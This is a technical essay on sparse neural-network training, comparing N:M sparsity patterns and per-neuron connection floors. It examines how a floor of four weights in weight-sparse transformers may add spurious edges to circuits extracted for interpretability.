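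Huang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in SR-STE. First, masking is abrupt. Under a 1:2 pattern, the weights 1.01 and 1.00 become 1.01 and 0. If a tiny update swaps their order, the network runs with 0 and 1.01. The straight-through estimator does not account for this jump, and its error grows in proportion to the size of the masked weight. Second, the decay shrinks large weights faster than small ones, so most changes to the mask involve weights near zero. In their measurements, the weights that SR-STE kept had an average magnitude of 0.095, while those entering or leaving the mask averaged 0.006. A weight's status last changed, on average, 47% of the way through training.

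Their alternative, CAST, runs the network with all its weights until the end of training and gradually pushes the unwanted ones to zero. It recomputes the 2:4 mask every ten steps. For each weight θ outside the mask, it replaces the optimiser's running average of gradients, μ, with

(1 − t/T) μ + (t/T) λ sign(θ),

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. Early in training the loss gradient dominates, so a useful weight can grow and enter the mask. By the end only the decay remains, and it pulls every masked weight towards zero at a similar rate. The final pruning step then removes almost nothing. Under CAST, weights changed status at an average magnitude of 0.106, compared with 0.142 for the kept weights, and the last change came 17% of the way through training.

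CAST also learns scale factors that offset the shrinkage and uses the original dense model as a teacher whose predictions the sparse model learns to match. The teacher adds about a third to the computation. The 2:4 hardware speeds up the finished model but not training, because the forward pass stays dense during training.

### What remains after training

Most of the increase in loss from one-shot pruning disappears when the model can adapt. The following results from Huang and colleagues are for LLaMA-2-7B with a 2:4 pattern, and all start from the trained dense model, which has a perplexity of 5.12.

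| Method | What adapts | Further training tokens | Perplexity | Loss above dense (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | Nothing | None | 11.29 | 0.79 |
| MaskLLM | Mask only | 2 billion | 6.72 | 0.27 |
| Retraining | Weights only | 10 billion | 5.78 | 0.12 |
| SR-STE | Mask and weights | 10 billion | 5.74 | 0.11 |
| CAST | Mask and weights | 7.5 billion | 5.58 | 0.09 |
| CAST, longer run | Mask and weights | 40 billion | 5.21 | 0.02 |

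MaskLLM learns which weights to keep in a 2:4 mask without changing their values, and this removes about two thirds of the added loss. Much of the added loss in the one-shot figures therefore comes from a poor choice of which weights to keep. Plain retraining reduces the added loss further, even with a mask chosen by magnitude alone.

These figures don't isolate the pattern's effect on loss, because the comparison has no unstructured model with the same further training, and the dense model had no further training. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the sparse 7B model scored 52.3% and the dense one 45.7%, a difference Huang and colleagues attribute partly to training data richer in knowledge. The gap of 0.02 nats may therefore make the pattern look less harmful than it is.

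CAST's advantage over SR-STE comes only partly from how it learns masks. On the smallest GPT-2, perplexity was 29.95 for the dense model, 38.30 with SR-STE and 31.24 with CAST. Replacing CAST's mask learning with SR-STE while keeping the teacher gave 32.61, so most of the improvement on that model came from the other components, chiefly the teacher. Mask learning mattered more on LLaMA-2-7B, where keeping the mask fixed raised CAST's perplexity from 5.56 to 5.79, a loss increase of 0.04 nats.

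Models trained on more data recover more slowly. LLaMA-3-8B's loss was still 0.09 nats above that of its dense version after 40 billion tokens. Huang and colleagues fitted a curve to runs of different lengths and predict that full recovery would take 95 billion tokens for LLaMA-2-7B and 1,211 billion for LLaMA-3-8B. The second figure is 30 times the length of their longest run, so it is only a rough indication that full recovery would take much more training.

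For trained networks, the best available evidence on the effect of the pattern itself comes from comparing group sizes at equal density. Zhou and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 with SR-STE and reported 77.0% accuracy at 2:4 and 77.4% at 4:8. At 25% density, accuracy was 75.3% at 1:4 and 76.2% at 2:8. Doubling the group size therefore raised accuracy by 0.4 points when half the weights remained and by 0.9 points when a quarter did. These differences are small, but they suggest that an exact pattern becomes more restrictive as density falls.

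Exact patterns can also interfere with learning. In *Sherry*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and each group of four has exactly one zero. Performance dropped because the evenly spread zeros made the matrix behave as if it contained only −1 and 1, and the gradients reaching earlier layers became too uniform. Adding a dense path that fades out during training solved the problem. The 1B model then matched the best method that placed its zeros freely, and the 3B model came within one point. Ordinary weights can take many more values, so they may not have this problem. The fix resembles the gradual schedules of CAST and DynaDiag, which also let the network use dense connections before removing them.

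### The price of guaranteeing outputs too

A transposable pattern guarantees fan-out as well as fan-in, but it is far more restrictive than an ordinary one. A random mask that satisfies 2:4 along the rows would need changes in 93% of its 4 × 4 blocks to become transposable.

Liu, Dvornik and Liu list results for several 2:4 training methods on DeiT-small, a vision transformer. SR-STE reached 79.6%. Bi-Mask, which uses separate masks for the forward and backward passes, reached 77.6%. A method labelled T-Mask, apparently the transposable masks of Hubara and colleagues, reached 71.5%.

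The eight-point loss, which would be a large penalty for guaranteed outputs, can't be attributed to the column constraint alone, because the methods differ in more than the shape of the mask and the table gives a single figure for each. The 4:8 pattern is also looser, and it is the one Hubara and colleagues recommend for transposable masks. DynaDiag offers some evidence that guaranteeing outputs doesn't cause a large loss, since its diagonals also guarantee them in square matrices and it nearly matched RigL on ViT-B/16 at 90% sparsity.

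A transposable mask speeds up only training, so a finished model needs one only if its neurons must have a guaranteed minimum number of outgoing connections. A fan-out floor can guarantee every neuron an output with a smaller increase in loss, because it doesn't restrict where those connections go.

### From half the weights to one in a thousand

Weight-sparse transformers are about 500 times sparser than a 2:4 network, so most N:M results come from much denser networks. Some experiments use sparser patterns than 2:4. For example, Liu, Dvornik and Liu trained ResNet-18 keeping two weights in every group of 4, 8 or 16. Without their additional regularisation, accuracy was 70.7%, 69.6% and 66.7% respectively. They didn't train unstructured networks of the same density, so these results don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of having fewer weights.

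Zhou and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 with a sparser 1:16 pattern, which has a density of 6.25%, and reached 71.5% accuracy. They compared it with unstructured networks at 95% sparsity, which have fewer weights. As a rough check, Lasby and colleagues report that RigL reached 72.8% at 90% sparsity and 69.6% at 95%. The 1:16 network, at 93.75% sparsity, falls between these results in accuracy. Its training recipe was different, and it had the advantage of a dense copy of the weights, which RigL does not keep. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the exact pattern caused a severe loss of accuracy at this density.

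Results are less encouraging in speech recognition. In *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently*, Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) pruned the speech model Whisper and then retrained it briefly. Models with a 2:4 pattern recovered to a usable level, but those with a 1:4 pattern failed in every test, across seven models and up to 4,000 steps of retraining. In the longest run, the share of wrongly transcribed words rose even as the training loss fell. Earlier work on another speech model, USM-Lite, used about 3,200 times as much training as that run. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude only that 1:4 fails with a modest amount of retraining, and leave open whether it would recover with as much as USM-Lite used. They didn't test unstructured pruning at the same 75% sparsity, so the failure may have little to do with the pattern.

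A 1:16 pattern is still 64 times as dense as a 1:1024 pattern, the nearest equivalent to the sparsest weight-sparse transformers. With 2,048 inputs, a 1:1024 pattern gives each neuron one connection from the first half of its inputs and one from the second half. If its two most useful inputs are in the same half, which happens about half the time, it can't connect to both. A 1:512 pattern gives each neuron four connections but allows only 9% of the possible sets of four inputs, while a floor of four allows all of them.

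The following calculation compares the rules at both densities by working out what share of the weights kept by unrestricted top-k masking each rule would force the mask to replace. The first two columns of figures assume that the largest weights are scattered at random over a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. The last column assumes that half of the neurons hold all of the largest weights, because trained weights within a neuron tend to be large or small together.

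| Rule | Density 1/2, scattered | Density 1/1024, scattered | Density 1/1024, in half the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-in floor of one | 0% | 7% | 25% |
| Constant fan-in | Under 1% | 27% | 53% |
| Exact N:M (2:4 or 1:1024) | 19% | 37% | 57% |

At a density of one half, nearly all of the disruption from an N:M pattern comes from fixing the number of weights in each group, and very little comes from giving every neuron the same number. At a density of 1/1024, equal counts per neuron cause most of the disruption. The perplexities of 2:4 models therefore mostly reflect a constraint that a fan-in floor doesn't impose. They don't show the loss a floor adds at extreme sparsity, where it must give weights to neurons that would otherwise have none.

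Replacing a weight does little harm if the new one is nearly as good. With independent, normally distributed weights, a 1:1024 mask would keep about 97% of the total magnitude that an unrestricted mask keeps, and a 2:4 mask 93%. The 1:1024 figure is high because the largest of 1,024 random weights is rarely much smaller than the largest of another 1,024. Replacements can do more harm in trained matrices, where a neuron whose weights are all small has no good weight to keep. How much a rule raises the loss at this density therefore depends on whether such a neuron can use the connection it receives.

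## The minimum of four weights per neuron in weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues directly tested a low floor at extreme sparsity and found that their minimum of j = 4 nonzero values for every neuron and attention channel raises the loss. They aren't sure they would use it again. Experiments with equal fan-in and N:M patterns don't measure how much a low floor hurts performance at this level of sparsity.

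### How the rule fits into training

The floor applies at the masking step, after AdamW has updated all the weights, including those that are zero. Before that update, training scales down the gradients if their root mean square is above 1. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, so the floor can't be met in one matrix by keeping fewer weights in another.

The floor has no effect at the start of training, because the matrices are dense. The number of nonzero weights then falls linearly, so most of the proportional reduction comes at the very end of annealing. In a matrix with 4,096 inputs and a final density of 1/1000, the average fan-in falls from 4,096 to 41 over the first 99.1% of the annealing period, and from 41 to 4.1 over the last 0.9%. Even if annealing lasts for 80% of training, as in the largest and sparsest models, this last drop takes only about 0.7% of the run, so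 a neuron that relied on 40 weights has little time to adapt to having only a few.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication with models trained on simple English stories, uses a gentler schedule in which the density falls exponentially. This slightly improved the loss. An exponential schedule that lowers the density to 1/500 spends 37% of the annealing period on the last tenfold reduction. The replication's description doesn't mention a floor on the number of weights per neuron, so it is unclear whether one was ever combined with the exponential schedule.

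### Which weights count towards the minimum

Gao and colleagues don't specify whether the four values are incoming weights, outgoing weights or both. If the rule covers query and key channels, it must be a fan-in floor for them, because they have only incoming weights, which come from the residual stream. The model multiplies each query channel's output directly by that of the matching key channel, with no weight matrix in between. Value channels and MLP neurons have weights on both sides, so for them the four values could be incoming weights, outgoing weights or both.

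Gao and colleagues don't mention the rule in the abstract or lay summary of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The documentation of the released models doesn't mention it either. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* describes code for running the models and viewing their circuits, but has only a placeholder for the training settings. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, the page for one of them, mentions only code for running the models.

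Anyone could answer the question by counting nonzero weights, though, because OpenAI released the weights of all the models in the paper. On any side that the rule covers, every neuron should have at least four, and many should have exactly four if the floor made much difference. The best models to check would be those from the main comparison of sizes. The model with the quotation-mark circuit is older, and OpenAI notes that its training differed from the published method, so it may not have had this floor.

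### The test with lower minimums

Gao and colleagues compared a minimum of four weights per neuron with minimums of two and one, and with no minimum. They trained models with 256, 512 and 1,024 residual channels, each at a range of learning rates. The best learning rate may differ between models with and without a minimum, so if all models were trained at a single rate, a difference in loss could come from the learning rate instead of the minimum.

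The paper reports in a footnote that the minimum worsens the loss, but it doesn't say by how much. The footnote also says the effect on interpretability is unclear. The chart of the experiment shows only pretraining loss, not circuit size, so readers can't use it to judge the effect on interpretability.

They worry that the floor may keep irrelevant neurons alive that training would otherwise have eliminated, which could make randomly chosen nodes look less monosemantic (less clearly tied to a single concept). They present random nodes as evidence that their models are somewhat interpretable, and they remove dead nodes before choosing the sample. That step would remove a neuron with no connections, but one that the floor keeps connected might still affect the output slightly and could then end up in the sample without having any clear meaning.

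The widest models in this test had half as many residual channels as most of the models in the paper. The result is therefore limited evidence about those wider models, because a floor of four takes up more of the budget as a model gets wider.

### When a floor of four is possible

If each neuron has d possible inputs, a matrix can meet a floor of j nonzero weights per neuron only if its density is at least j/d. For a floor of four, the lowest possible density is 1/256 with 1,024 residual channels, 1/512 with 2,048, and 1/1,024 with 4,096. A fan-out floor on MLP neurons has the same limit, because each neuron can write to as many residual channels as it can read from.

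At a density of 1/1000, a model with 2,048 channels is therefore too narrow for a floor of four. The sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained have about this density, but they are probably twice as wide. The smallest model in the main comparison has 7.4 million weights, which matches eight layers with 256 channels. Each larger model has about four times as many weights as the one before, up to 1.9 billion. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the widths probably run from 256 to 4,096.

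The table shows the approximate average fan-in of a neuron for each combination of width and L0 budget on that assumption.

| Total weights | Likely width | L0 = 0.9M | L0 = 1.9M | L0 = 3.7M | L0 = 7.4M | L0 = 14.8M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4M | 256 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 (dense) | – |
| 29.7M | 512 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| 118.8M | 1,024 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 475.1M | 2,048 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
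| 1,900.5M | 4,096 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Most of these averages are well above four, which fits the "few dozen connections" per neuron that Gao and colleagues mention in their announcement. But with 4,096 channels and 1.9 million nonzero weights, the density is about 1/1000, and there are only slightly more weights than the floor requires. With 4,096 channels and 0.9 million nonzero weights, a floor of four would be impossible. Gao and colleagues may not have trained that model, since its density is half what they give for their sparsest models.

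A floor produces nearly constant fan-in when it takes up almost all the weights a matrix keeps. An MLP layer usually has four neurons for each residual channel, so with 4,096 channels it has 16,384 neurons, and its incoming matrix has about 67.1 million entries. At a density of exactly 1/1000, the matrix keeps 67,109 weights. The floor of four per neuron reserves 65,536 of them, which leaves 1,573, or 2.3%, to give some neurons more than four.

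The floor also conflicts with the change that most helped these models, widening them at a fixed L0 budget. Each doubling of the width doubles the number of neurons and therefore the number of reserved weights. With 1.9 million nonzero weights, a floor of four reserves about 6% of them at a width of 256, 50% at 2,048, and nearly all at 4,096. An even wider model would need a larger budget or a lower floor. A floor of one would allow two more doublings.

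### How many weights the floor displaces

Reserving a weight costs nothing if masking would have kept it anyway. The cost comes from neurons that would otherwise have fewer than j weights. If neuron i would have c_i weights without the floor, the number of weights that the floor displaces is

Σ_i max(0, j − c_i).

Suppose that, with a fixed budget of 12 weights, three neurons would have nine, three and zero without a floor. A floor of four adds one weight to the second neuron and four to the third, so the first must lose five. Every neuron then has four weights, which is constant fan-in. In a larger matrix, where the budget exceeds what the floor requires, the added weights displace the smallest ones that would otherwise have survived and that the floor doesn't protect.

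For a random mask with an average fan-in of m, the number of weights per neuron approximately follows a Poisson distribution. A floor of four is then expected to displace this share of the budget:

e^(−m) (4 + 3m + m² + m³/6) / m.

Random masks are an optimistic case, because the weights of a trained neuron tend to be large or small together. The last column of the next table instead assumes that, without the floor, half of the neurons would have no weights and the other half would share the budget at random.

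| Average fan-in | Reserved by a floor of four | Displaced from a random mask | Displaced if half the neurons would be empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12.5% | Practically none | 6% |
| 16 | 25% | Under 0.001% | 13% |
| 8 | 50% | 0.7% | 25% |
| 4.1 | 98% | 18% | 49% |

With a random mask, the floor has little effect until the average fan-in, m, drops below eight. But when many neurons would otherwise be empty, it matters at every density in the table. If a fraction q of neurons would otherwise have no weights, the floor moves at least 4q/m of the weight budget to them, and this share only halves each time m doubles.

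This may explain why the floor raised the loss even in fairly narrow models. In the main comparison, models with 256 to 1,024 channels have an average fan-in of at least eight, so a floor of four would change less than 1% of a random mask. If the models in the floor experiment had similar densities, the effect on the loss suggests that magnitude masking leaves many neurons with very few weights. But the chart doesn't give their densities, and those models may have been sparser.

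The number of displaced weights is only a rough guide to the damage, because a replacement may be nearly as useful as the weight it displaces. Gao and colleagues measured the net effect and found it harmful.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication on simple stories, did not use the densities at which a floor is most restrictive. Its three sparse models had 1,024, 3,072 and 4,096 channels at densities of 1/64, 1/200 and 1/500, which gives average fan-ins of about 16, 15 and 8. A floor of four would displace at most 0.6% of a random mask in any of them. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of the three tasks, and two of them did on the third. Small circuits therefore don't seem to depend on giving each neuron only a few connections.

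### Dead neurons that keep their weights

Gao and colleagues introduced the floor to reduce the number of dead neurons, but they still list "many dead neurons" among the limitations of their method because these neurons make training less efficient. It is unclear whether the floor reduced that number at all, since the ablation chart shows the loss and not how many neurons were dead.

The floor also reserves at least four weights for each dead neuron. Without it, masking could zero all of a dead neuron's weights and keep more weights elsewhere in the matrix. If the average fan-in is eight and a quarter of the neurons are dead, the dead neurons take up at least 12.5% of the matrix's weight budget.

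A floor helps if it keeps enough neurons connected until they become useful, but it hurts if most of the neurons it protects never do. The increase in loss suggests, though only indirectly, that the second effect was larger in these models. A better test would be to count the dead neurons at each minimum and track how many neurons with exactly four weights later gain more. The test could also involve removing the floor after annealing, so that masking could remove the neurons that were still useless.

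### An accidental test of equal counts

In the early experiments, the buckets of an approximate top-k method lined up with matrix rows, which unintentionally tested equal counts per row, and training got somewhat worse. The approximation itself probably wasn't the cause, because Gao and colleagues found that their models aren't especially sensitive to approximate selection as long as the last few steps of training use the exact method. More likely, training got worse because weights in different rows no longer competed with each other.

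It is less clear whether the buckets equalised fan-in or fan-out. In the paper's definition of nodes, a row of an MLP layer's first matrix holds the weights leaving one residual channel, and a row of its second matrix holds the weights leaving one neuron. If the buckets followed rows in this sense, the accident equalised fan-out, not fan-in. The paper also doesn't report the density or the amount of damage. The accident is therefore weak evidence about the size of the harm, but the direction of the effect agrees with the floor experiment and with the results for SRigL, which lost accuracy at high sparsity when it had to keep every neuron.

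### 2:4 patterns in the same models

The trial of 2:4 patterns had a different purpose, to make multiplication faster. On NVIDIA's H100 chip, the tensor cores, which multiply blocks of numbers, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. The general-purpose cores reach only about 60 trillion, but they can skip scattered zeros. By those figures, skipping zeros should be faster at densities below about 6%, but in practice Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose cores were faster only below 1%.

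A 2:4 pattern lets the tensor cores skip some of the zeros too. It improved speed mainly at densities between 1% and 50%, and usually by less than the theoretical factor of two. This is partly because the program has to compress each matrix in two layouts, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, and the mask can change at every step.

This version of the pattern only sets a maximum number of nonzeros per group, so it doesn't guarantee any neuron a minimum number of weights. It mostly restricts the mask early in training, when density is higher. No matrix with a density above 50% can satisfy it. At 25% density, about 5% of the groups in a random mask exceed the maximum, and at a density of 1/1000 only about four in a billion do. Gao and colleagues don't report how the pattern affected the loss.

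Even with faster multiplication by sparse matrices, the largest remaining computation would be the gradients of the weights, which requires multiplying two dense matrices however few weights the model keeps. Computing gradients only for the surviving weights would take much less compute, but a neuron at the minimum would then be stuck with the same four connections. Gao and colleagues think it may be possible to approximate the choice of weights or to spread the computation for it over many steps, as RigL does.

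## How a forced connection could enter an extracted circuit

Gao and colleagues measured how their floor of four weights affects the loss, but not how it affects circuits. The weights that the floor forces a model to keep could appear in circuit diagrams as meaningless edges, depending on what those weights learn to do and how researchers extract circuits.

### Forced edges and spurious edges

A forced edge is a nonzero weight that masking keeps only because a connectivity rule requires it. The term describes how the weight survived training, not what it does. A spurious edge is one that appears in a circuit but does not contribute to the behaviour researchers want to explain.

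An edge can be forced without being spurious, because a protected weight can grow until the neuron relies on it.

A weight that the floor didn't force in can also be useless, because top-k masking selects weights by size. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows how poorly size can predict usefulness. It studies "virtual weights" in a dense one-layer model, which are the direct effects of one unit on another, computed by multiplying matrices. Helpful and harmful virtual weights occurred at every magnitude. Deleting the 70% with the least effect on the model's predictions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. These figures don't carry over to sparse transformers, because virtual weights aren't stored parameters, but the useless connections in this model arose without a floor.

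The finished weights of a model are enough to narrow down which ones were kept only because of the floor. Suppose that masking reserves each neuron's four largest weights and then fills the remaining places by size. If a neuron has more than four weights, its smallest was kept for its size, so the smallest weight among all such neurons is the cutoff. Every forced weight is below the cutoff and belongs to a neuron with exactly four weights. The list of weights that meet both conditions will be slightly too long, because without the floor the cutoff would have been lower and a few of these weights would have survived anyway.

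This test identifies weights that would have been pruned at the last masking step if not for the floor. It can't show which weights a model trained without a floor would lack, because that model would have developed differently from the start.

### Three kinds of spurious edge

Setting an edge's weight to zero and measuring the change in the model's predictions shows whether the edge affects them. The result can depend on the text used and on whether the rest of the model is still in place, so there are three kinds of spurious edge.

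| Kind of edge | Effect in the full model, on general text | Effect in the full model, on the task | Effect in the extracted circuit, on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inert | No | No | No |
| Off-task | Yes | No | No |
| Artefact | Yes or no | No | Yes |

An inert edge has no measurable effect anywhere. It could still have a very small effect, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could not distinguish changes in loss below about a millionth of a nat from noise.

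An off-task edge matters to the model but not to the behaviour under study. For example, a neuron that helps close strings might also read from a channel that matters only inside comments. If the circuit keeps that channel for another reason, the edge appears in the diagram even though it plays no part in closing strings.

An artefact works only after the researcher has deleted the rest of the model. Deletion changes the inputs of the remaining nodes, so they can take on roles they didn't have before. In one circuit from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a node separated questions from other sentences after pruning but not in the original model. The circuit may need an edge into such a node even if that edge plays no part in how the original model performs the task.

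Redundancy complicates the test. If two edges carry the same signal, removing either may change little, even though removing both would break the behaviour. Gao and colleagues found similar redundancy in their bracket-counting circuit, where one attention layer repeats a signal from the layer before. They could delete the repeat after scaling up the original. Redundant edges still contribute to the behaviour, so it would be a mistake to call them spurious.

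An edge can also make a model's predictions worse. In the one-layer model, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. A harmful edge isn't spurious if it affects the task, because an explanation without it would mispredict the model's output.

### How Gao and colleagues extract a circuit

Their pruning method leaves the trained weights alone and learns which nodes to delete:

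1. Attach an on/off mask to every node. The masks sit where each attention or MLP block reads from the residual stream, on the MLP neurons, on the query, key and value channels, and where each block writes its result back.
2. Give each mask a parameter between −1 and 1, and turn the node on if the parameter is positive. The same setting applies to every token of every prompt.
3. Run the model on examples of the task. Each deleted node outputs a constant, its mean activation over the pretraining data.
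4. Calculate the objective, which is the task loss plus ck, where k is the number of nodes that are on and c is the price of a node.
5. Adjust the mask parameters by gradient descent. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.
6. Search for the k that exactly reaches the target loss, usually 0.15, and rescale the circuit's outputs to correct its confidence.

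Each task has two possible answers, and a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct one. The results depend heavily on settings such as the penalty per node, so an automatic tuner makes 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. The reported circuit size is the geometric mean of the edge counts across 20 tasks.

The objective is based on the number of nodes, although the reported measure is the number of edges. The procedure chooses only which nodes to keep, so every nonzero weight between two chosen nodes belongs to the circuit, whether or not the weight is useful.

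Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that this can make a circuit look simpler than it is. Zhang pruned trained vision transformers and extracted circuits for individual image classes with a similar node-based method. At 70% and 90% sparsity, the circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense model's circuits, but no fewer nodes. Removing the same share of weights everywhere would be expected to cause a similar reduction. Because these models were pruned after dense training, the result doesn't show that circuits in weight-sparse transformers are smaller for the same reason.

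Whether a forced edge enlarges a circuit also depends on how edges are counted. Gao and colleagues count an edge only if the circuit contains both of its ends. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, count every nonzero weight through which a selected unit reads or writes, even if it leads outside the circuit. Under that rule, a forced edge would enlarge the circuit whenever its neuron was selected, and a floor of four read weights and four write weights would give each selected neuron at least eight edges.

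### The argument that floors add spurious edges

The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the big advantage of weight sparsity as the certainty that interactions are sparse, with "no interference weights". Interference weights are connections that are irrelevant or harmful to a model's behaviour. A floor would weaken this advantage if it filled circuits with irrelevant connections. The argument that it does so has four premises:

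1. A floor keeps weights that masking would otherwise have zeroed.
2. Some of these weights remain useless.
3. Some of the useless weights join two nodes that the circuit keeps.
4. Node pruning can't remove them.

**A floor does keep extra weights.** It couldn't have raised the loss in the tests of Gao and colleagues without changing some masks.

Whether the extra weights stay useless depends on the neuron. A floor can force weights on an idle neuron, which would otherwise have no connections, or on a narrow neuron, which is useful but needs fewer than four inputs.

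The forced weights of an idle neuron are likely to stay useless. If AbsTopK never passes the neuron's output, these weights can only decay toward zero, without reaching it. A weight of 0.000001 adds as much to the edge count as a weight of 1.

A narrow neuron is active, so its extra weights receive gradients. If one is useless and shrinks, another weight of the same neuron can take its protected place. With 2,048 possible inputs, training has a good chance of finding one that helps slightly with some kind of text, so these extra weights are more likely to be off-task than inert, although nobody has measured this.

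**Few useless weights connect two nodes that are both kept in the circuit.** Idle neurons have the most useless weights, but there is little reason to include them in a circuit. Narrow neurons do belong in circuits, but most of their extra weights connect to nodes outside the circuit.

Suppose an MLP layer can read from 2,048 residual channels, and a circuit keeps three of the layer's neurons and five of the channels. Each neuron has four incoming weights, all forced. Training has made one weight in each neuron useful, and that weight comes from a kept channel. The other nine weights across the three neurons come from random channels and are irrelevant to the task.

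| What the forced weight joins | Expected number | In the circuit | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kept neuron and the channel it uses | 3 | Yes | No |
| A kept neuron and a deleted channel | 8.98 | No | No |
| A kept neuron and another kept channel | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |

Each irrelevant weight has a 4 in 2,047 chance of coming from one of the other kept channels. Only about one in 57 such circuits would contain a spurious edge, even though every weight entering their neurons is forced. The same calculation applies to outgoing weights and the channels a neuron writes to.

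Weights from deleted channels are not counted as edges, but they still affect the computation. A deleted channel is fixed at its mean, so a weight from it adds a constant to the neuron's input, as a bias does. A circuit diagram can therefore show no forced edges even though its neurons still depend on the constants those edges add.

Larger circuits include more irrelevant weights per neuron. If each neuron has three irrelevant weights, the expected number of spurious edges per neuron is about 3r/d, where r is the number of kept channels and d is the total. This is about 0.15 when 100 of 2,048 channels are kept, and rises to 0.45 when 15% are kept. Keeping 15% is plausible for a complicated behaviour, since Zhang's circuits for recognising image classes contained about 15% of the dense model's nodes.

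The assumption of random positions could also be too optimistic. The gradient of an incoming weight is proportional to the activity of its channel, so the largest weights of many neurons may come from the same few highly active channels. If circuits also keep those channels, irrelevant weights will often come from kept channels. In the example, if each irrelevant weight were 50 times as likely to come from another kept channel, the expected number of spurious edges would rise from 0.02 to 0.9, alongside three useful ones.

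The string-closing circuit is an example from a real model. Its two MLP neurons, value channel, and paired query and key channels have 41 edges in total. If the model had a floor of four on both incoming and outgoing weights, 32 of these edges would be required, so a large share could be forced. However, only nine of the 41 are in the circuit. In the other two circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand, the components average 47 and 14 edges each, so a floor would probably explain fewer of their connections.

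**Node pruning can't remove an edge between two nodes that the circuit needs.** Suppose neuron P uses channel 1, neuron Q uses channel 2, and P also has a useless weight from channel 2. The circuit needs all four nodes, so it contains three edges, including the useless one. Deleting channel 2 would remove that edge but also Q's input, because the two neurons are in the same MLP block and share a mask for that channel.

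Gao and colleagues say that their pruning method also often keeps a few nodes with negligible effect on the task, which they remove by hand when they study a circuit closely. They did this for only three circuits, whereas the circuit sizes they report are averages over 20 tasks. A neuron with negligible effect could therefore remain in a circuit by accident, along with any forced edges between it and other kept nodes.

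Leftovers of this kind might add more edges than stray weights between useful nodes. In the bracket-counting circuit, Gao and colleagues left 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons out of their explanation. These had 1,217 edges to the rest of the network, compared with 283 for the six channels they kept. But at least some of the omitted nodes were redundant rather than idle, so the floor was not necessarily responsible for them.

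Even if all four premises are true, a floor may not make circuits larger overall. Each weight that the floor saves displaces another, which may have been just as useless. The displaced weight may also have been more likely to appear in a circuit, because it usually belonged to a better-connected and more useful neuron. A floor could then replace spurious edges inside circuits with useless edges outside them. The premises show that forced edges can be spurious, but not that a floor increases the total number of spurious edges.

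### Clean circuits and worse random samples

The harm may instead appear outside circuits. If a floor keeps a neuron alive needlessly, circuit pruning should delete the neuron and all its edges. The tuner starts with a penalty of 0.0001 per node. At that penalty, a neuron is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001 nats, which most idle neurons would not do.

A random sample of neurons isn't filtered this way. If a fifth of the living neurons are idle and connected only because of the floor, about a fifth of the sample will seem meaningless, even if every circuit is clean. Gao and colleagues suspect that their floor has this effect. The same floor could therefore look harmful in a random sample but not in the extracted circuits.

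A researcher who wants to understand a whole model, instead of one behaviour at a time, has no task loss to identify irrelevant neurons with. Anyone tracing the connections of the string-closing components therefore has to examine all 41 edges, including any that the floor forced.

### Useful work spread over more nodes

A floor could also enlarge circuits without adding any spurious edges. Suppose a neuron detects eight tokens, each through its own channel, and writes the result to one output channel. This takes 10 nodes and 9 edges. If the floor moves half of the neuron's inputs to another neuron, the two can split the detection and write to the same output channel. The circuit then has 11 nodes and 10 edges. Because every edge is useful, zeroing edges one at a time would not reveal the increase.

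Zhang's results provide indirect evidence on whether equal fan-in has this effect. The average circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and between 15.6% and 15.9% after pruning with Wanda, which keeps fan-in equal. Fine-tuning without pruning also enlarged the circuits slightly. Plain magnitude pruning enlarged them by 2.12 percentage points, more than twice as much as Wanda with the same retraining.

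In these models, Wanda, which leaves each neuron the same number of connections, spread decisions over fewer nodes than ranking weights by size alone did. Wanda also factors in the size of each input, which could explain the difference. At 70% or 90% sparsity, each neuron still has many connections, so the comparison is weak evidence about neurons with only four.

### Pruning edges instead of nodes

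The direct way to remove a spurious edge is to give every edge its own mask. Gao and colleagues say this would be ideal, but they prune nodes because doing so is computationally simpler.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, argue for node-level circuit discovery in dense models because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. They count 2.3 million possible edges between just two MLP layers of GPT-2. Their method masks whole blocks, attention heads and single neurons at the same time, and uses 5 to 10 times less memory than earlier methods.

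Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, showed that masking edges is practical when the edges join whole attention heads and MLP layers rather than single neurons. When a mask removes an edge, the receiving component gets the signal that the sender would have produced for a slightly altered prompt. On a task where GPT-2 must identify which of two people received an object, their circuit matched the full model's predictions as well as the next-best method's circuit did, with 2.65 times fewer edges. Their method also exactly recovered the correct circuits in two small transformers built from known programs.

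Much of the overhead comes from the residual stream. Each component may now receive a different selection of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them together. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 chips for CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters.

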